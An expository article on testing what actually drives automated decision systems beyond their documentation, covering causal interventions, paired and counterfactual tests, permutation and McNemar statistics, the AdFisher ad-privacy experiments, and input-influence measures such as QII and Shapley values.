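# Testing what actually drives an automated decision system, beyond what its documentation says

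## What documentation claims, and what it means for a factor to drive a decision

An automated decision system takes information about a case and returns a decision, such as whether a bank grants a loan, where a post appears in a feed, which risk score a defendant receives, or which job applicants a recruiter sees. Most such systems contain a model, which is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases. Rules, filters, instructions and settings surround the model, and changing any of them can change the result. A decision system is this whole deployed arrangement. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, also uses the word "system" broadly. In its examples, hiring alone involves sourcing, screening, interviewing, selection and evaluation, and so-called automated systems rarely operate without some human judgment.

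Documentation here means any account a maker gives of how its system decides, whether the law requires it or the maker volunteers it. Checking these accounts is one of the main purposes of an audit. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compare them to fuel economy figures, which car manufacturers must disclose and the US Environmental Protection Agency can then audit. A decision system has no single figure like that to check, so a tester must first work out what the documentation commits its maker to.

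### Four kinds of account

Technical papers and model cards come from the people who build the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the card as a one- to two-page record of the model's type and version, its intended uses, and its measured performance for different groups of people. A card's central claim is therefore about how well the model works, for whom and for what. The template includes the features the model uses, but Mitchell and colleagues add that developers need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and a card can follow the template closely without giving the weight of any input. (The template's "Factors" heading refers to the groups, instruments and environments across which performance might vary, not to the inputs that drive a decision.) Many cards leave out parts of the template. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating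 model cards automatically, cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues that found the evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete.

A notice to the affected person makes a narrower claim, about one decision. In the United States a creditor who turns down an applicant must give the specific reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes a commentary on this rule. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The creditor need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do, without a word on whether the residence was too short. (In May 2025 the bureau withdrew two circulars on these notices,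 one of them about complex algorithms, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records; the commentary is a separate text and is not on that list.)

European law requires more information about method. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) arose after the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria failed to give a customer meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that whoever is responsible for the processing must describe the procedure and principles actually applied.

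Platforms explain how they rank content in general. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. These must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform can therefore comply without listing minor criteria. If it leaves a factor off the list, it is claiming only that the factor is not among the most significant, and the factor may still affect the ranking.

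Source code makes the most detailed claim of the four, which is that these instructions, in this order, produce the decision. Where a number appears in the code, a reader can see exactly how it enters the calculation. But the claim is true only if the published code is the code that runs. And if the code subtracts a penalty whose size is set in an unpublished settings file, a reader can see that there is a penalty but not how large it is.

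### An invented lender

An invented lender makes the remaining definitions concrete. It publishes this rule:

score = 50 + 0.4 × (income in thousands) − 0.5 × (debt ratio in percent)

The debt ratio is the share of income spent on repaying debt. The lender says it approves every applicant who scores 60 or more. Its actual system also subtracts 8 points from anyone who lives in a postcode on a certain list, which the lender doesn't mention in anything it publishes. The results for three applicants, each with a debt ratio of 20%, are as follows.

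| Income (thousands) | Score by the published rule | Score with the penalty | Decision outside the listed postcodes | Decision in a listed postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64 | 56 | approve | refuse |
| 90 | 76 | 68 | approve | approve |
| 45 | 58 | 50 | refuse | refuse |

A factor is anything that can vary and might change the decision, such as an input (income), a component (a fraud filter) or a setting (the pass mark of 60). A factor is a driver if deliberately changing it, with everything else fixed, changes the system's output. Postcode changes the invented lender's score by 8 points for all three applicants, so it is a driver of the score, but it changes the decision for only one of them. At a debt ratio of 20%, the penalty turns approval into refusal only for incomes from 50 up to, but not including, 70. A tester who sees only decisions, not scores, and tries incomes of 45 and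 90 will find no effect. Whether a factor is a driver therefore depends on which output the tester examines, and a test that finds no effect rules one out only for the cases it covered.

### Three ways for documentation and system to disagree

The postcode list drives decisions, but the documentation leaves it out. The CFPB commentary describes an acceptable method for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice, which is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose those averages are 22 points for income, −11 for debt and −1 for postcode, which with the base of 50 make 60. The applicant with an income of 60, in a listed postcode, has 24, −10 and −8. She does better than average on income and debt but 7 points worse on postcode, so an accurate notice would give her postcode as the only reason. A notice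 that gave her income as a reason would be false, even though income is a real driver of the lender's decisions.

Documentation can also name a real driver but get its weight or form wrong. Suppose the lender had no postcode list but took off 0.8 points for each percentage point of debt instead of the published 0.5. The same applicant would then score 58 instead of 64, and the lender would refuse her. A notice that gave "debt ratio" as the reason would be accurate, since the US rule does not require the weight, but the published formula would be wrong. The form would be wrong if, for example, income counted only up to 80 thousand and the documentation omitted this limit. The applicant earning 90 thousand would then score 72 instead of 76, and a further rise in pay would add nothing. Testing only whether each factor matters would miss both errors. To catch them, a tester has to measure how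 much the score changes with each factor, and do so at several levels of income. This is harder when factors overlap or act together.

An omission is a driver that the documentation lacks, or gives with the wrong form or weight.

Documentation can also have the opposite fault of naming a factor that has no effect. The lender's website might list "time in current job" among the things it considers, although no value of it ever changes a score. Tschantz (2022) argues formally in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that knowing a model receives an input does not establish that the input has any effect, because the model could return a constant whatever its inputs. This fault can harm applicants, who may stay in a bad job to improve a score that time in job does not affect. It is also harder to prove than an omission. If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, one pair of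 applications that differ only in postcode and get different scores shows that postcode affects the score. But even if a thousand pairs that differ only in time in job get equal scores, the factor could still matter for some kind of applicant the tester did not try.

### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose a journalist obtains the invented lender's records and finds that it approved 30 of 100 applicants from the listed postcodes and 80 of 100 from elsewhere. The lender does use postcode, but these records do not establish that. Suppose every applicant has a debt ratio of 20%, and that 30 of the applicants from the listed postcodes and 80 of those from elsewhere earn 90 thousand, while the rest earn 45 thousand. An applicant earning 45 thousand scores 58 under the published rule and fails even without a postcode penalty, so a lender that followed the published rule would approve exactly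 30 and 80. The real system approves the same applicants, because the penalty changes no decision at either income. The two systems produce identical records of who was approved, so no statistical analysis of those records can distinguish them.

A tester can distinguish the published rule from the real system by changing an applicant's postcode while holding income fixed. If the tester gives the applicant earning 45 a listed postcode, her score stays at 58 under the published rule but drops to 50 in the real system. Income can't explain the drop because it hasn't changed. If the lender reveals only its decisions, the tester needs an applicant closer to the pass mark, such as the one earning 60, who goes from approved to refused when the postcode changes.

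This reasoning uses the interventionist idea of cause, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have both worked out in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the basic idea: if one thing causes another, then changing the first in the right way changes the second. To intervene is to set a factor to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to have. In the encyclopedia's example, a barometer's reading goes with the weather because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm.

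Pearl represents a system as a set of equations, each standing for a separate mechanism. To intervene on a factor is to strike out the equation that used to determine it, write the chosen value in its place, and leave every other equation alone. He marks this with the operator "do". In the journalist's records,

P(approve | postcode listed) = 0.30 and P(approve | postcode unlisted) = 0.80.

Now assign all 200 applicants to listed postcodes and leave their incomes as they are. The lender approves the 110 who earn 90 thousand, so

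P(approve | do(postcode listed)) = 110/200 = 0.55,

and assigning them all to unlisted postcodes gives 0.55 again. The whole observed gap of 50 percentage points came from income. Tschantz explains why the two kinds of probability differ: learning someone's postcode also gives information about whatever goes along with postcode, and setting the postcode cuts that link. The 0.55 is the same for the published rule and for the real system, as this pool has nobody near the pass mark. On scores the two differ at once, since the penalty lowers the average by 8. Woodward's version of the theory allows for this by defining an effect relative to a background, meaning the values that the other causes have at the time.

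It is easy to make the same mistake with records of real decisions. *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses a study of parole rulings by Danziger and colleagues. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% early in the day to nearly zero just before the judges' food break, then returned to about 65% after it. Danziger and colleagues suggested mental fatigue as the cause. The chapter uses the study to warn about confounding variables, which are other causes that vary along with the one under study.

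To avoid the same problem, an intervention has to meet Woodward's conditions. In short, the tester alone sets the factor, the tester's act affects the outcome only through that factor, nothing else that affects the outcome has influenced the tester's choice, and the other causes stay unchanged. A drug trial breaks the second condition when patients improve because they were given a pill, whatever it contained. A test of the invented lender would break it if the lender used the address to look up a credit file. A new postcode might then bring up a different file with a different debt ratio, and the tester could not attribute the fall in the score to the postcode list. Randomised designs guard mainly against breaches of the third condition, in which the chosen value is tied to some other cause.

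Postcode in the journalist's records is also a proxy, an input that carries information about another factor because the two are correlated. Tschantz distinguishes this weaker sense of the word, as in "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending", from a stronger one that describes how a model works, as in "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) makes the same distinction by treating proxies as strong predictors of a protected class and defining "proxy use" separately. Under the lender's published rule, postcode would be a proxy for income but would not drive decisions. In the real system it is both a proxy and a driver. Tschantz warns that association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could accuse almost any feature of being a proxy, which is a good reason to test for use as well. Changing the postcode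 shows that it moves the score, but not why the lender drew up the list or whom it had in mind.

### What a tester can reach

Which interventions are possible depends on access. Cen and Alur define black-box access as the ability to query a system on inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs, "but nothing further". For the invented lender, this means sending in applications and reading the replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should have at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box access also suits intervention well because, as Tschantz notes, observing and intervening are equivalent when a tester sets every input to a model. They can differ when the tester does not control some inputs, such as the credit file that the lender fetches itself.

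White-box access lets a tester inspect and alter a system's internals, such as a model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). The tester could then find the 8-point penalty, set it to zero and rerun the same applications. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also includes the training procedure and source code in white-box access, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class source code, documentation and training data as "outside-the-box" access. They want auditors to state what access they had, because the results are hard to interpret otherwise.

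Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries alone, partly because a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the components separately, and so may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter placed after it. Cen and Alur favour black-box audits because they are easy to repeat and still work when the underlying model changes, but accept that such audits have blind spots, including the developer's intentions. With queries that return scores, a tester could establish that the invented lender takes 8 points off an applicant's score for a listed postcode, but not whether an employee typed in the list or a model derived it from past loans.

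## Randomised tests that change one input at a time

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers treated Black and White applicants differently by answering real job advertisements with pairs of invented CVs. The CVs in each pair were identical except for the name, which was White-sounding on one (Emily, Greg) and Black-sounding on the other (Lakisha, Jamal). Employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often, about the difference that eight more years of experience would make. *Testing discrimination in practice*, which describes the study, traces this kind of test to the 1970s, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used it to study how minority home buyers and renters fared.

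Holding everything else fixed is harder when testers appear in person than when they apply in writing. Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships, in pairs that differed by race or gender. They chose testers aged 28 to 32 with similar education, dressed them alike, gave them similar rented cars and had them memorise a script. Dealers' final offers to the Black men were still about $1,100 higher than those to the White men.

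Software is easier to test than people because, as Cen and Alur point out, people can behave differently when someone audits them. But a live platform keeps a record of earlier visits, changes from hour to hour, and takes in information from advertisers and other users that the tester never sees. Before testing one, it helps to define exactly what it means for an input to affect an output.

### Information flow as cause and effect

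*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) borrows its definition of information flow from computer security, where engineers want to ensure that secret data entering a system cannot influence what unauthorised users see. Their formal condition, noninterference, requires that any two input sequences that differ only in the secret part produce the same visible outputs. If the system behaves partly at random, the probabilities of those outputs must be the same. Information flows from the secret input to the visible outputs when this condition fails.

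Tschantz and colleagues proved that information flows from an input X to an output Y exactly when X has an effect on Y in Pearl's sense. That is, there must be two values x₁ and x₂, and some fixed setting z of the remaining inputs Z, for which

P(Y | do(X = x₁, Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x₂, Z = z)).

This extends the definition of a driver to systems whose output varies by chance. It also lets someone testing a website use the experimental methods and statistics that biologists use to test a drug.

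A tester who sees only inputs and outputs provably can't be certain that information flows from one to the other, because a website whose outputs didn't depend on its visitors could have produced the same outputs by chance. The tester also can't return the site to its earlier state and try the other input. Testers can instead use many accounts and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

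The formula also requires the other inputs to stay fixed, but outsiders cannot control what advertisers bid. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treat Google and its advertisers as a single system, which makes the bids part of the system instead of inputs to it. As a result, a flow of information through the combined system may not happen within Google alone. For example, Google might pass information about a visitor's behaviour to an advertiser, who then bids differently.

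### Building the test

In one experiment, the researchers tested whether visiting car websites changes the ads that Google later shows on an unrelated news site. They varied whether a browser visited the car sites, which they took from the top results for searches such as "BMW buy". They then counted ads containing words like "bmw" or "vehicle". They recommend using pilot runs to choose such keywords.

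The test accounts were ten copies of the Firefox browser running on one machine, each with its own empty history and cookies. The accounts must be exchangeable, though not necessarily identical, meaning that before the test begins there is no reason to expect any one of them to receive different ads from the others.

A script then picked five browsers at random to visit the car sites. The other five sat idle for just as long, so that all ten began collecting ads together. Without the wait, the groups would have differed in time of day as well as in browsing. Small differences between browsers remain after random assignment, but only chance decides which group each browser joins, and the statistical test allows for that. Each browser then loaded a page of the *Times of India* ten times, with five text ads per load, and so collected up to 50 ads.

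The machine could run only ten browsers at once, so a tester who wants to use more accounts runs them in batches, or blocks. Because ads change over time, the tester randomly splits each block into treated and control accounts and compares accounts only within the same block. Otherwise, a difference between Monday's ads and Tuesday's could be mistaken for an effect of browsing.

### The permutation test

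Suppose the five treated browsers receive 9, 11, 12, 14 and 16 car ads, and the five controls receive 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The totals are 62 and 7, a difference of 55. If browsing had no effect, each browser would have received the same ads whichever group the script put it in, and the labels "treated" and "control" would be arbitrary. The tester can therefore relabel the browsers in every possible way and see how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

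There are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways to choose five browsers out of ten. Only the real choice gives a difference of 55 or more, since any other swaps a high count for a low one. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the factor has no effect, is

p = 1/252 ≈ 0.004.

If the tester did not say in advance which group should receive more car ads, the mirror-image assignment also counts, and p is 2/252, or about 0.008. Overlap between the groups also raises p. If the tester had stated the direction in advance, but the treated browser with 9 ads had received only 2, three assignments, including the real one, would give a result at least as strong, and p would be 3/252, or about 0.012.

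The number of accounts limits how small the p-value can be. With three treated and three control accounts, there are only 20 possible assignments, so p cannot fall below 0.05 however large the effect. Tschantz and colleagues criticise an earlier design by Guha and colleagues for this reason, since it compared one treated browser with two controls and could never produce a p-value below about 0.17.

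They ran the car experiment 20 times. The keyword count gave the lowest possible p-value, 1/252, in 13 runs and a p-value below the usual cutoff of 0.05 in 18. The chi-squared test, a common test for counts, gave far smaller p-values when applied to the individual ads, but it assumes that observations are independent, and ads shown to the same browser are not. When they repeated the experiment without sending any browser to the car sites, the permutation tests each gave one false alarm, about what a 5% cutoff should produce in 20 runs, while the chi-squared test gave 12.

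### McNemar's test for counterfactual pairs

Unlike an ad platform, a lender's scoring program may accept the same application twice with one detail changed. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 such counterfactual pairs, with name A on one application and name B on the other.

| | Approved with name B | Refused with name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with name A** | 600 | 40 |
| **Refused with name A** | 15 | 345 |

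The program approves 640 applications under name A and 615 under name B. The effect of the name is therefore (40 − 15)/1,000, or 2.5 percentage points. McNemar's test sets aside the 945 pairs in which the decision stayed the same and looks at the 55 in which it flipped. If the name had no effect and the flips came from randomness in the program, each would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 in 55 tosses, in either direction, is about 0.001. The usual shortcut computes

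(40 − 15)²/(40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

and looks the result up in the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives nearly the same answer. Using chi-squared is safe here because the test counts each pair once, provided that one pair does not affect another.

If the program always gives the same answer to the same application, a single flip proves that the name affects its decisions. The tester then needs the p-value only to judge whether name B is at a disadvantage overall among the kind of applicants sampled. With 28 flips one way and 27 the other, for example, the name would decide 55 cases but leave the approval rates almost equal. If the program is partly random, the tester should also submit some applications twice with the same name, to see how often decisions flip when nothing has changed.

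Small effects need many pairs because random flips partly hide them. In 200 pairs, 8 flips in one direction and 3 in the other is a 2.5-point effect, but the p-value is 0.23. If decisions flip in 5.5% of pairs, a tester needs about 690 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point effect at the 5% level. A 1.25-point effect takes about 2,760 pairs, and a 0.5-point effect about 17,000. Halving the effect quadruples the number of pairs needed because the noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of that number.

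A test that finds no effect only limits how large the effect could be. The standard error of the effect in the table is √(55 − 25²/1,000)/1,000, or 0.74 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9 points. If the flips had split 28 to 27, the interval would have been about −1.4 to 1.6 points. A lender that decides 100,000 applications a year could still be refusing about 1,500 more people under one name than under the other. Even if no decision flips in 1,000 pairs, changing the name could still change the decision in up to about 0.3% of cases like those tested.

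Cen and Alur compare the assumption of no effect to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. This presumption favours any claim in the documentation that an input has no influence, so a test with too few pairs will usually fail to refute the claim, even if it is false.

### AdFisher and Google's Ad Settings page

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used these methods in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* to check Google's Ad Settings page, a form of documentation. The page showed users the interests and demographic details Google had inferred about them and let them edit the list. The researchers wanted to know whether browsing could change a person's ads without changing what the page showed. Their tool, AdFisher, runs browsers in blocks of ten, randomly splits each block in half, gives each half different instructions, and records both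 the ads and the settings. In total, they ran 21 experiments with 17,370 simulated users and collected over 600,000 ads.

The tester does not have to guess which ads will differ, because AdFisher trains a classifier, a model that predicts from a browser's ads alone which group the browser belongs to. In a typical experiment of 1,000 browsers, it trains the classifier on 900 and tests it on the remaining 100. If the ads had nothing to do with the groups, the classifier would be right about half the time. AdFisher then runs the permutation test on the classifier's accuracy, relabelling browsers only within blocks. The 100 test browsers are kept out of training because, among hundreds of different ads, some will always differ between two groups by chance. The researchers also raised their p-values to allow for the number of experiments on each question.

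In the main experiment, 500 browsers visited the top 100 websites on substance abuse while 500 others idled. Afterwards the Ad Settings page listed no interests for any of the 1,000. The ads had changed, however. The classifier identified the groups with 81% accuracy, and the adjusted p-value was below 0.00005. Google had shown ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed about 3,400 times to browsers that had visited the substance-abuse sites, and never to the others. (The paper's table adds up to 3,409, while its text gives 3,309.)

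| Websites visited | Ads collected from, in 2014 | Classifier accuracy | Significant after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | *Times of India*, May | 81% | yes |
| Substance abuse | *Times of India*, July | 98% | yes |
| Substance abuse, after ten popular sites | *Times of India*, July | 65% | yes |
| Substance abuse | *Guardian*, July | 62% | yes |
| Disability | *Times of India*, May | 75% | yes |
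| Mental disorder | *Times of India*, May | 59% | no |
| Infertility | *Times of India*, May | 57% | no |
| Adult websites | *Times of India*, May | 52% | no |

The substance abuse result held in all four versions. For disability, the settings page did change, but none of the interests it listed related directly to disability. Yet Google showed the treated browsers 1,076 ads for mobility lifters and standing wheelchairs, and showed the control browsers none.

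The page worked better as a way to control ads. Among browsers that had visited a dating site, those that then deleted the dating interest received different ads from those that kept it. In a separate experiment, the number of ads containing words such as "dating" or "romance" fell from 109 to 34. So the interests on the page affected the ads, but the list was incomplete.

How serious the omission is depends on what the page claimed. Datta and colleagues suspect remarketing, in which ads follow people who have visited the advertiser's website, because Watershed's site was among the 100 that the browsers visited. If so, Google may never have inferred an interest in drug treatment, and the page could have been accurate if it listed only inferred interests. A user who took the empty page to mean that Google was using nothing about her would still have been wrong. In IBTimes UK's *Google found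 to specifically target men over women*, a Google spokeswoman points to the "Why This Ad" notice, which also offers users an explanation but which AdFisher did not record.

### Who caused the difference

Another AdFisher experiment set the gender on the Ad Settings page to male for half of 1,000 browsers and to female for the rest, then sent them all to the same 100 employment websites. Google showed the male group ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times, and the female group 318 times. The classifier told the two groups apart with 93% accuracy. Because the researchers had assigned gender at random, the setting must have caused the difference, barring a very unlikely draw. But they could not tell who had made the system respond that way.

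*Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018) considers four possible causes of the difference. Google's staff could have programmed it. The advertiser, the Barrett Group, could have asked Google to show the ad to men. Other advertisers could have bid more to reach women and so displaced the coaching ad. Or Google's software could have learned from real users' clicks that men were more likely to respond.

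The Barrett Group denied targeting by gender and said it had sought people over 45 with high pay and executive experience. That targeting alone does not explain the result, since the simulated users all behaved identically and had no age or salary for Google to detect. If Google inferred those things from gender, it must have learned the connection from real people. Rival bids are another possible explanation. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker report their field test of an ad for careers in science and technology. They asked for gender-neutral delivery, but fewer women than men saw the ad, and they suspected that competition to reach younger women was the reason. Google suggested the same explanation to a journalist who asked about the AdFisher result.

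The 2018 researchers placed ads themselves and found that Google's platform let them target job ads by gender. The Barrett Group could therefore have done the same, but the finding does not show that it did. This uncertainty about the cause limits which claims in a company's documentation an auditor can refute. The experiment that changed the gender setting contradicts any claim that the setting has no effect on ads, but it cannot refute one company's claim about its own part in the process, because the tester changed an input to all the companies together.

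### Three threats to a test

Test accounts can affect one another. Tschantz and colleagues compared the ads a browser received when running alone with those it received when running alongside seven others. In all four trials, the browser running alone saw a greater variety of ads, for example 37 different ads against 25. The permutation test is still valid for detecting whether the factor has any effect, because if it has none, relabelling the browsers changes nothing, even if they interact. The measured size of the effect is less reliable. If an advertiser spends a fixed budget on the treated accounts, the controls will see fewer of its ads than they would have alone, and the difference between the groups will exaggerate the effect.

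A system can also change during the test or soon after. Blocking deals with changes during the test, but only if the tester also assigns treatments at random within each block. Tschantz and colleagues raise this concern about a study by Sweeney, who searched for names over a month and found that ads suggesting an arrest record appeared more often with characteristically Black names. She gave no details of how she allocated names to searches. No test design can prevent the system from changing afterwards. When Datta and colleagues repeated the gender experiment in July 2014, the executive coaching ads had dropped from 2,170 to 48. All 48 went to the male group, but the difference between the groups' ads was no longer statistically significant. The problem grows over longer periods. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier tests of the app's recommendations after three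 years, using about nine person-months of work, and reports that the situation had changed significantly.

Unrealistic inputs are the hardest threat to judge. AdFisher's browsers had no browsing history, ran from one internet address and visited 100 websites on a single subject. Google could have recognised them as automated, so their ads might differ from those that ordinary users see. Simulated behaviour may also fail to reach the system. In some of the TikTok tests, the recommender may not have used the test accounts' explicit actions, and following another user did not seem to work on the web version even for ordinary accounts. A tester who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that following people has no influence on what TikTok recommends. A test can also be too short to detect an effect. When Tschantz and colleagues had two browsers visit websites popular with women or with men,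 Google took about 30 hours of browsing to infer a gender.

Making test accounts more lifelike can make it harder to isolate the effect of one input. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes a December 2025 test of TikTok's advertising that paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21. The only sign of age was the date of birth given at registration. This isolates the effect of stated age, but real teenagers also reveal their age through what they watch, and the platform may respond to that too. If the tester also makes the younger account behave like a teenager, the accounts differ in both stated age and behaviour, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents that reason about each item before acting on it. They should behave more like people than a fixed script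 does, but a tester still has to choose whom they imitate.

### Changing a name is not changing a race

Some critics of paired tests accept the statistics but question what the tester has changed. A name on a CV may suggest social class as well as race, and employers may prefer names that are common and familiar. Critics have used both points to explain the callback gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. Bertrand and Mullainathan produced evidence against both explanations, but the debate continues. Changing a pronoun raises similar problems. If a tester changes "she" to "he" in a reference letter that mentions captaining the women's hockey team, the change also makes the letter strange.

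Better materials would help with these problems, but the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have a more basic objection. They argue that race and sex are not traits a tester could change while leaving the rest of the person the same. In their view, where people live, how they speak and how others treat them are part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society. If they are right, "the same applicant, but Black" does not describe any definite person, and no paired test can measure the effect of being Black.

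In the car study, Ayres and Siegelman gave all testers the same clothes and script to try to isolate race from everything that goes with it. But dealers may discriminate partly by reacting to dress and manner, and the design left that part out of the measurement. The researchers did not standardise accents, a choice one could defend by arguing that accent is part of how people understand race. *Testing discrimination in practice* concludes that such designs arguably give a lower bound on discrimination. It also casts doubt on whether the sizes of the measured effects mean much outside the experiment.

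One reply is that the test measures the effect of the signal, not the trait. Datta and colleagues say that they cannot create people who differ in gender, so they study a gender setting instead. Testing the signal is usually enough for checking documentation. If a lender states that names play no part in its decisions, and changing the name changes a decision, the statement is false, whatever the name conveys. Testing the signal is less useful for finding out how the lender treats Black applicants. A system could ignore names and still treat those applicants differently because of their postcodes, and a test that changed only names would miss this. Kohler-Hausmann herself considers paired tests valuable, because the unequal treatment they expose triggers a strong and valid moral intuition.

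Another kind of experiment avoids the difficulty by changing what the decision-maker can see. A journal editor can randomly assign each incoming paper to reviewers who know the authors' names or to reviewers who do not, then compare how papers by women fare in each case. The experiment changes nothing about the authors and uses their sex only to group the papers. It measures the effect of hiding names on real submissions, but only someone who controls the review process can run it.

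## Measuring influence when factors overlap or act together

Checking a claim about an input's weight requires measuring how much the input affects decisions, not just whether it does. This is hard when inputs carry the same information or have an effect only in combination.

### Influence on a score and on a decision

Suppose that half the invented lender's applicants from listed postcodes earn 60 thousand and half earn 90 thousand, all with a debt ratio of 20%. The hidden 8-point penalty lowers the lower earners' scores from 64 to 56 and the higher earners' scores from 76 to 68. With a pass mark of 60, the penalty causes only the lower earners to be refused, so it reduces the average score for applicants from these postcodes by 8 points and their approval rate by 50 percentage points.

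Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, make the tester choose between such outputs at the start. The tester names a quantity of interest, Q, which can be any number that summarises the system's behaviour, such as one person's outcome or a group's approval rate. The Quantitative Input Influence (QII) of input i is then

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ).

X stands for the applicants as they are, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same applicants after the tester replaces input i with a value drawn at random from the whole population and leaves their other inputs unchanged. Because the value is drawn independently of an applicant's other inputs, the replacement breaks any correlation between them and input i.

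Suppose half of the lender's applicants live in listed postcodes, and let Q be the approval rate among those who do, which is 0.50. If each of their postcodes is replaced with a randomly drawn one, the new postcode is unlisted half the time. Applicants earning 60 thousand then pass half the time and those earning 90 thousand always pass, so the rate rises to 0.75 and the influence of postcode is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. If Q is instead the group's average score, the influence is 62 − 66 = −4. Both figures are half the size of the effects above, because half the draws put the applicant back in a listed postcode. The definition also allows a fixed replacement value, and giving everyone an unlisted postcode yields −0.50 and −8. Two auditors could therefore correctly report influences that differ by a factor of two.

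Datta and colleagues tried the measure on classifiers they had trained themselves, not on deployed systems. Some used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and others used a survey of young people to predict whether someone had been arrested. The researchers trained four types of model on each dataset, once with gender among the inputs and once without. They then measured how often replacing gender with a random value changed the model's decision. The decision changed in 1.2% to 14.9% of cases, depending on the model, when gender was an input, and never when it was excluded, as the measure's definition guarantees.

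The correlation between gender and the decisions barely changed. In one census model it went from 0.218 with gender to 0.215 without it, and in one arrest model it rose from 0.247 to 0.260. A tester who had only the correlations could not have told which models used gender.

In another experiment, Datta and colleagues added discrimination of known strength to the system. They randomly assigned ZIP codes to people and had the system reject every member of a protected group in a chosen share of those ZIP codes. The measured influence of gender on the census classifier rose almost in proportion to that share.

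QII requires control over every input, as well as a set of realistic cases to draw replacement values from. A lender testing its own system would have both, but an outsider testing a web service usually would not.

### When no single change matters

For more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, no single input could change their classification when replaced on its own. Datta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule that selects only people who are both old and on a high income. If someone is young and poor, changing only their age or only their income doesn't change the result, even though the rule uses both.

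Filters can hide each other's effects in the same way. Suppose the invented lender adds one filter that refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year and another that refuses anyone with a debt in collection. An applicant with a high score fails both. If the tester switches off only one filter, the other still refuses her, so testing them one at a time on this applicant would show no effect from either. She gets the loan only if the tester switches off both.

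To find such cases, a tester has to change factors together. QII extends to a set of inputs S:

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ),

where the tester draws the replacement values for the whole set jointly, so that they fit each other. The extra influence of input i, once the tester has already replaced S, is ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S). This can be zero for one choice of S and large for another, so the tester needs a way to combine the results.

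Datta and colleagues use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players of a cooperative game. The tester changes the factors one after another, credits each with the difference it makes at its turn, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(factors before i, plus i) − v(factors before i)].

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n factors, and v gives the effect of changing a set of factors together. For the two filters, v is 1 if switching off the filters in a set gets the applicant her loan, and 0 otherwise.

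| Order in which the tester switches the filters off | Credit to missed-payment filter | Credit to collections filter |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then collections | 0 | 1 |
| Collections, then missed payment | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the applicant who failed both filters, each filter gets half the responsibility for the refusal. For an applicant who fails only the missed-payment filter, that filter would get all of it and the other none. If the lender tells the first applicant only about her missed payment, she can wait a year, apply again and get a second refusal.

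A value of one half can also describe a different system. Suppose the lender refuses only people who fail both filters. Switching off either filter now gets the applicant her loan, so the filter switched off first accounts for the whole change, and each filter's average is again 1/2. Testing one filter at a time distinguishes the two systems, because neither filter has an effect when failing one is enough for refusal, while each has a full effect when refusal requires failing both. A tester should therefore report the effects of single factors and of sets alongside the Shapley values.

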